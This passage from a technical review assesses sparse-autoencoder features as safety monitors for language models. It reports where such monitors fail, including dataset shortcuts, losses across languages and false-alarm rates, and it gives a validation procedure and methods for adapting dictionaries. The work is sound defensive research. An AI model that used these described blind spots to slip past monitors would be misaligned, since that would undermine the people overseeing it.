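- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If so, even a perfect dictionary wouldn't make a sparse probe work.
- The dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training could fix.
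- Accidental patterns may have features that are just as clear as those for the real concept, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real one.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) supports the last explanation. It tested classifiers for malicious prompts using published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B and found that SAE features were also susceptible to shortcuts in the datasets.

The study covers only one concept in one model, and the dense probe was so accurate that SAE features could not have beaten it. It shows only that a sparse probe can generalise worse than a dense one.

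### Results on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet sounds happy. They used the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries made for those models, so a change of model version can't explain their results.

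The researchers tested what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, kept the one with the best validation score, and measured it on separate test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

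They had expected SAE probes to do better where a dense probe is hard to train, so they also tested four difficult conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Positives made up 5% to 95% of examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No advantage over logistic regression |
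| Covariate shift | Test text in another language, with altered names, or otherwise unlike the training text (8 tasks) | Often worse than logistic regression |

One failure under covariate shift came from a feature that was too narrow. The feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the text was translated into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A dictionary with more French in its training text might have learned a broader feature, so the failure may be due to the dictionary's fit. A user who tested the monitor only in English would not have noticed this failure.

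The choice of baseline also mattered. When the researchers pooled SAE features by their maximum over all tokens, SAE probes beat baselines that used only the last token on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% without pooling. The researchers then gave the baselines an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight:

score = Σ_t s_t (x_t · v), where s_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_u exp(x_u · q)

Here x_t is the raw activation on token t, and q and v are learned vectors. Adding this baseline reduced the SAE win rate to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels describe a similar problem in a forum post about the work. When they picked the best method by test score, SAE probes seemed to win on some noisy datasets, but they couldn't reliably identify the better method in advance from validation scores.

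Other evidence also suggests that the problem lies with SAEs in general. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs and found no significant improvement from newer ones. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that a new training objective substantially improved out-of-distribution results, but that probes on raw activations still did better.

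Linear probes can fail on new text too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, a linear probe can fit the training data well and still fail on new combinations of those concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested how well SAE features and linear probes could tell answerable from unanswerable questions, and results for both varied widely between datasets. On one dataset, a few SAE features did well but the linear probe did badly.

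### Where SAE monitors have done well

The Qwen team's toxicity classifier, which flags a text if any of a few chosen features fires, is the most relevant success for someone borrowing a dictionary, because it needs no training after the SAE. To choose the features, the team compared how often each one fired on toxic and clean texts:

Δ_i = share of toxic texts on which feature i fires − share of clean texts on which it fires

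*Qwen-Scope* reports tests on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B in 13 languages, with 4,000 texts per language for choosing features and 1,000 for evaluation. In English, the best layer reached an F1 above 0.90 in both models, and using more than a few features helped little. Choosing features from only a tenth of the texts preserved 99% of the performance. Features chosen in English also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

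The toxicity experiments compare the classifier only with variants of itself, such as versions that use less data or several layers. They include no linear-probe baseline, so they can't show whether the SAE improved detection. Half the test texts were toxic, which also makes F1 hard to apply to ordinary traffic. If precision and recall were both 90%, the classifier would flag 50 of the 500 clean texts. At the same rate, 100,000 harmless messages would produce 10,000 false alarms. A user can reduce these by raising the threshold above zero, but this would lower recall somewhat.

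Two studies that did include baselines also partly favoured SAEs. Tillman and Mossing trained a dictionary on the base version of GPT-4o, then fine-tuned the dictionary on conversations with ChatGPT-4o. With enough labelled data, probes on its pooled features detected harassment, violence and false answers better than last-token probes on raw activations, but they generalised worse in two of four tests on new kinds of text. The comparison did not include an attention probe, and adding one might have reduced the SAE probes' advantage.

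*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a monitor that the interpretability company Goodfire built to find personal information in English and Japanese messages to an AI agent. Because of privacy rules, Goodfire had to train the monitor's probes on synthetic messages and then use them on real ones. SAE probes kept more of their recall on real messages than raw-activation probes or attention probes, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. A smaller model fine-tuned for the task did as well or better, depending on how the researchers counted matches.

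Goodfire trained its SAE on English and Japanese text, so the result is evidence for using SAEs that suit the task, but it doesn't show that a borrowed one would work. It also suggests that SAE probes may be better at labelling individual tokens than at judging whole prompts, the task most of the negative studies tested.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

SAE features also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for separating their harmful and harmless examples seemed to detect question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and removed this and other formatting differences. Without that cleaning, the dense probe might have learned the same shortcuts.

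Kantamneni and colleagues also found flaws in datasets by examining features. On a task of distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing, one feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled for grammar, another feature repeatedly conflicted with labels that turned out to be wrong. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, 25% of the labels differed from the majority vote of three language models.

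The researchers later found the same faults without an SAE, for example by running a linear probe over millions of tokens and reading the text that activated it most. But Kantamneni and Engels say the SAE made the work considerably easier, because tools such as Neuronpedia already exist. They also expect the simpler method to miss some shortcuts, such as one that is only the second or third most important pattern.

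This use also avoids much of the difficulty of reusing a dictionary. Smith and colleagues point out that the faults are in the data, so the SAE needn't belong to the model being monitored. A team could inspect its training examples with Gemma 2 and a Gemma Scope dictionary, then train a linear probe on a different model.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) draws on such results to distinguish tasks where the user specifies a concept in advance from tasks where the concept is the answer. Detection and steering are of the first kind, and simpler methods often work better for them. The second kind includes finding out what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it does addition. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts for these tasks, which a linear probe can't do.

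They also give a reason to expect weak results in detection. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information about a token than the original activation does, so a classifier has less to use. However, they acknowledge that some newer results on known concepts, such as those from Goodfire's monitor, are more positive.

The distinction fits most of the evidence on monitoring, and it suggests a way to combine the methods. A team can search the dictionary for unexpected patterns in its data or in a monitor's mistakes, collect labelled examples of whatever it finds, and train a linear probe to detect it. However, the search can reveal only concepts the dictionary has features for.

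### Validation before use

A team that still wants to monitor with SAE features should compare them with simpler methods on its own traffic.

1. Divide the labelled examples into three parts: one for choosing features and fitting probes, one for comparing methods and setting thresholds, and one for the final test. Keep near-duplicates and messages from the same conversation in the same part.

2. Train the baselines on the same examples, using the exact model that the monitor will watch. They should include a linear probe on the same layer's activations and, if the SAE monitor pools over tokens, an attention probe. Also try asking a language model directly whether each message contains the concept.

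3. Set every threshold on harmless messages from the real system. A sample of 200 is too small for a 1% false-alarm rate, because only about two messages lie above the threshold. With 10,000 messages, about 100 do, so the estimate of the rate is accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

4. Compare recall at the same false-alarm rate, and report it separately for each language, message length and type of harm. Leave at least one of these groups out of training entirely to see how each method handles something new.

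5. Run the monitor on live traffic without acting on its alarms, and have people review a sample of the messages it didn't flag as well as those it did. Repeat the threshold check whenever the model, the chat format or the mix of users changes.

Suppose that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, an SAE probe catches 70% of harmful English messages and 40% of harmful Portuguese ones, while a linear probe catches 78% and 69%. The team should deploy the linear probe. The team can still look for SAE features that fire on the Portuguese messages the linear probe missed, since these may reveal a kind of request missing from the training examples.

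If the two methods perform about equally, the SAE probe's readable features may justify its extra computation. The team can also use either method as a low-compute first filter and have a language model check the messages it flags. Kramár and colleagues found that combining probes with a prompted model in this way gave the best accuracy while using little computation.

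## Fine-tuning or retraining a dictionary that does not fit

A borrowed dictionary can fail because the wrong features fire, because it has no feature for the concept, or because it can't reconstruct the new model's activations. These faults call for different remedies, which vary greatly in cost:

| Option | SAE training needed | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the dictionary and select features afresh | None | Reconstruction is good, but the old features fire on the wrong text |
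| Fine-tune it, or add features to it | Roughly 5 million to 1 billion tokens | It lacks features for chats or a specialist subject |
| Train a new one | Roughly 500 million tokens to many billions | It fails on most text, or the layer has no dictionary |
| Use no SAE | None | The user can name the concept and has labelled examples |

Selecting features again is worth trying before fine-tuning or retraining a dictionary. In Galichin and colleagues' refusal experiment, reselecting features turned a weak intervention into one that removed most refusals, with no change to the dictionary. Large developers also reuse dictionaries. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents, and then applied it to chats with later versions of the model.

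### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues the original training on new activations. The user loads the dictionary's weights, runs the new text through the new model, and minimises the same loss, usually on far fewer tokens than the original run used.

If the makers folded a scale factor into the saved weights, the user should undo that before training further. With a factor of 50, raw activations are 50 times as long as those used in the original training, so squared errors are 2,500 times as large. A JumpReLU sparsity penalty tuned for the original scale would then have almost no effect.

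Existing features can be slow to take on new concepts because each one learns only from the tokens on which it fires. On one token, the gradient of the squared error for feature i's decoder direction is

∂‖x − x̂‖² / ∂d_i = −2 f_i (x − x̂)

which is zero whenever the feature's activation f_i is zero. A feature that never fires on the new text gets no gradient from this loss, and one that does fire usually has a job already.

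Suppose a feature for numbers has decoder direction d and always fires with an activation of 1. In a chemistry text, 1 number in 50 is a boiling point, a concept with direction c that the dictionary lacks. If the other features stay the same, the decoder direction with the lowest average error is d + 0.02c. Fine-tuning therefore tilts the number feature slightly toward boiling points, but the dictionary still has no separate feature for them.

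A 2024 experiment on Gemma 2B found something similar. A researcher took a general dictionary and textbooks on single subjects, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject, and compared three methods:

- fine-tuning the general dictionary on the textbooks
- training a small new dictionary on the textbooks alone
- training a small dictionary on the general dictionary's reconstruction errors, then using the two together

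The first two methods preserved the model's predictions slightly better. But the fine-tuned features were almost the same as the originals, especially in their encoder rows, and the same passages activated them most strongly. The features from the dictionary trained on the errors were rarer in web text and less similar to the originals. In a blind comparison, two reviewers also judged these features more specific to the subject than those from the dictionary trained on textbooks alone. The experiment covered one model and a few subjects, and longer fine-tuning might have changed the features more.

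### Adding features to a fixed dictionary

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tested the third method more thoroughly. They kept a general dictionary fixed and trained a small one to predict its error, e = x − x̂. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs.

Their add-on had 1,024 features, about 5 of which were active per token. They compared it with other methods on a dictionary they had trained for layer 24 of Qwen2.5 7B, giving each method 1 billion tokens of new text. These are the results for United Nations debates:

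| Method | Unexplained variance, debates | Unexplained variance, general text | L0, general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 30.7% | 28.1% | 50 |
| Add-on trained on the errors | 22.6% | 28.1% | 50 |
| New features trained inside the dictionary | 22.6% | 28.4% | 52 |
| Fine-tuning every feature | 15.0% | 48.5% | 81 |

Full fine-tuning gave by far the best reconstruction of the debates but made reconstruction of general text much worse. That tradeoff may be acceptable for a monitor used on only one kind of document. A chat monitor needs to handle both kinds of text, so an add-on is safer.

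The add-on helped most with languages that the original dictionary handled poorly. Unexplained variance fell from 46.8% to 26.5% on Portuguese text and from 65.2% to 30.5% on Japanese. The method also reduced unexplained variance on chemistry text from 44.9% to 29.8% when applied to a published Llama Scope dictionary.

Koriagin and colleagues found that an add-on trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the explained variance on general text by up to 31%. With more than 200 million tokens, the reduction was below 1%. A user should therefore test the combined dictionary on general text, even if the intended use is narrow.

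O'Neill and colleagues argue that researchers should train dictionaries for single domains instead of ever larger general ones. Their medical dictionaries gave more precise steering on medical text. However, a dictionary limited to one domain may be of little use elsewhere.

### DeepMind's comparison of chat dictionaries

The original Gemma Scope release included dictionaries for an instruct model, but they were trained on pretraining documents formatted as user prompts, with no rollouts. When SAE probes for harmful intent gave disappointing results, Smith and colleagues suspected that these dictionaries lacked features specific to chat. They trained new dictionaries from scratch on chat data alone, and also fine-tuned the existing ones on chat data.

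Both methods improved the probes by about the same amount, though neither matched a linear probe. Several variations also made little difference to probing:

- starting from a base dictionary or from one of the original instruct dictionaries
- starting from an earlier point in the original training, so that the total number of steps matched training from scratch
- adding the prompts from the probing task to the fine-tuning data

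The team also tested whether the existing features struggled to learn chat concepts because they already represented other concepts. They re-initialised some of the features at random before fine-tuning, but this made no clear difference to probing results.

Without re-initialisation, fine-tuning from a base dictionary gave slightly better label scores than fine-tuning from one of the original instruct dictionaries. Fine-tuning with re-initialisation could lower the scores. Smith and colleagues suggest that the short fine-tuning run trained the new features less well than the long original run had trained the ones they replaced.

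This result doesn't contradict the textbook experiment. Smith and colleagues mainly measured how well dictionaries detected one concept, while the textbook experiment measured how new and specific the features were. A dictionary could gain many features for chat without getting better at detecting harmful intent. Differences between training runs could also have hidden a small benefit.

Smith and colleagues recommend taking a dictionary trained on pretraining text and fine-tuning it on a small amount of chat data. In the 2024 transfer tests, fine-tuning on 5 million tokens was enough to bring a dictionary for the base Mistral-7B model close to one trained from scratch on the instruct model.

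### Gemma Scope 2's recipe

Google used this approach for every instruct dictionary in its next release. McDougall and colleagues started each one from the corresponding base dictionary and fine-tuned it on chats. The user prompts came from two public collections, OpenAssistant's oasst1 and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma 3 models wrote the responses.

Starting the instruct dictionary from the base dictionary's weights reportedly made training converge faster and sparsity easier to control. It also lets users compare the two dictionaries directly, because each instruct feature usually starts as the base feature with the same number. They can check whether the two features still point in the same direction and activate on the same text.

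Because the prompts are public, someone with a customised Gemma 3 model can follow the same procedure, starting from Google's instruct dictionary and generating responses with the customised model. The prompts should also include some from the intended use, since general chats may contain few examples of a rare concept.

Users of Qwen's instruct models have more reason to fine-tune a dictionary. *Qwen-Scope* covers only one instruct model. He et al. offer dictionaries for the instruct versions of three Qwen3 models, but trained them on FineWeb-Edu, a public web collection, rather than on rollouts.

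How chats are fed to the model may also matter. SAE training often joins unrelated texts and cuts the result into equal blocks, so the model can attend to the end of one conversation while processing the next. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared this with processing each conversation separately. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, 21.1% of features were high-quality with separate conversations, compared with 10.2% with joined chats and 7.0% with joined web text. Each SAE had only about 41 million training tokens, so the gap might be smaller after longer training, but keeping conversations separate is easy in any case.

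### Starting from a smaller model's dictionary

If a model has no dictionary, a smaller model in the same family may have one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved dictionaries between models by learning two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. For activations of the same token in a small and a large model,

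x_small ≈ P x_large + p

x_large ≈ Q x_small + q

The transferred dictionary maps a large-model activation down, applies the small model's SAE, and maps the result back up. These steps combine into one ordinary SAE with the weights

W_enc′ = W_enc P

b_enc′ = W_enc p + b_enc

W_dec′ = Q W_dec

b_dec′ = Q b_dec + q

This works only if the dictionary takes raw activations. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, which normalise each token separately, don't fit the formula.

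The transferred dictionaries did better than random ones but were poor substitutes for fully trained ones. Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, unexplained variance rose from 21% to 42%. One reason is that the smaller model has fewer dimensions. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M's have 768, so the transferred decoder directions can't cover a third of the larger model's dimensions.

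Transferred weights are still a good starting point for further training. For this Pythia pair, starting from them instead of random weights took 30% to 50% less computation to reach an explained variance of about 90%. These figures include training the maps but not collecting the activations, and they apply only if someone has already trained the small model's dictionary. For narrow dictionaries, training the maps can take more computation than the transfer saves. Chen and colleagues tested only pairs of models from the same family, so the saving may not carry over to unrelated models.

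### Adapting the model to the dictionary

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) left the SAE fixed and fine-tuned the model. They replaced the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, then trained LoRA weights to bring the model's predictions closer to its original ones. With Gemma Scope dictionaries, training on 15 million tokens removed 30% to 55% of the loss increase caused by the replacement, but the loss got worse on 37% of tokens.

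Whether this is still a study of the original model depends on which layers get the extra weights. For JumpReLU dictionaries, the researchers changed only the layers after the SAE. The activations entering the dictionary stay the same, so the same features fire, and a monitor that reads those features does not improve. For TopK dictionaries, they could also change earlier layers, which alters the activations entering the dictionary.

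Results about how features affect the output need more caution, because the later layers have changed. Suppose a dictionary has no feature for refusal. Its reconstruction omits part of the refusal signal, so the model refuses less often. The new weights might restore the refusals by responding more strongly to a feature for violence. Suppressing that feature would then reduce refusals in the retrained model, but it might not in the original.

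Chen, Engels and Tegmark acknowledge that changing the model will be unacceptable for some uses. They also argue that inserting a reconstruction already changes the model's behaviour, and that their method brings it closer to the original. After training, activations in later layers were slightly closer to the original ones than with the SAE alone. This is a fair defence when the reconstruction has to replace the activation, but steering doesn't require that, because adding a direction or clamping a feature can preserve the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

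Adapting the model helps little when the dictionary lacks the needed features, because the dictionary doesn't change. Any effect found in the adapted model should be tested again in the original.

### How much data a new dictionary needs

A new dictionary may need much less data than the large releases used, depending on its purpose. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used four SAE designs and three language models.

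One of their measures, loss recovered, compares the loss increase from the SAE with the increase from replacing the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = 1 − (increase with the SAE) / (increase with zeros)

Following Paulo and Belrose, they also counted strict matches with the reference: features for which matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder directions pick the same partner, with both cosines above 0.7. These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, with loss recovered given for a width of 16K and K = 80:

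| Training activations | Loss recovered | Both methods pick the same partner | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 98.5% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 98.5% | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 98.7% | – | – |

The smallest run looked almost finished when judged by loss recovered, but hardly any of its features strictly matched the reference. The pattern was similar in Qwen3-8B, where strict matches rose from 1.1% at 5 million activations to 18.2% at 50 million. ReLU dictionaries for Gemma matched more often, with 28.4% at 5 million and 47.3% at 50 million.

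Loss recovered is a lenient measure because its baseline is setting a whole layer's activation to zero, which greatly increases the loss. The unrecovered share was 2.1% at 5 million activations and 1.3% at 500 million, so the smaller run's loss increase was about 60% larger.

It is unclear how far the 28.9% strict match rate is from the best achievable figure, because Ghosh and colleagues don't compare two 500-million runs with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose found a 42% match for Pythia-160M, so even two full-length runs would not match completely. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data makes two dictionaries converge only if there is a single best set of features and training finds it, conditions that may not hold in practice.

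Other measures did not improve steadily with more data. Label scores went up in some settings and down in others. In the ReLU dictionaries for Gemma, absorption was lower with 5 million activations than with 500 million.

For the smallest budget, the researchers kept 1% of the activations from each batch of a stream of about 500 million tokens. Using 5 million consecutive tokens instead would cover fewer topics and might give worse results. They also tried choosing activations that were as different from each other as possible. This often raised label scores but worsened reconstruction, partly because it favoured activations with large norms, so random sampling is the safer default.

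### Keeping results comparable

A dictionary retrained with little compute can reconstruct activations well and still have different features from the original. Labels, steering strengths and monitoring thresholds from the old dictionary then don't apply to the new one. If a published finding doesn't replicate with the new dictionary, a team can't tell whether the model has changed or the new dictionary just divides the activations differently.

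Matching the features helps only if the match is close. Both matching methods agreed on one pair from the ReLU dictionaries, whose average cosine was between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet the feature from the small run responded to medical words, particularly about cancer, while its match in the reference responded to mathematics and code. The team should also check that matched features fire on the same tokens, as in the earlier test across seeds.

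A fine-tuned dictionary is easier to compare with the original because each feature starts from a known one. The team can compare features with the same number and relabel those whose direction or top passages have changed. An add-on makes comparison simpler still because it leaves the old features unchanged. To check an earlier finding on a new version of the model, the team should run the old dictionary alongside any replacement, even if the old one reconstructs the new activations less well.
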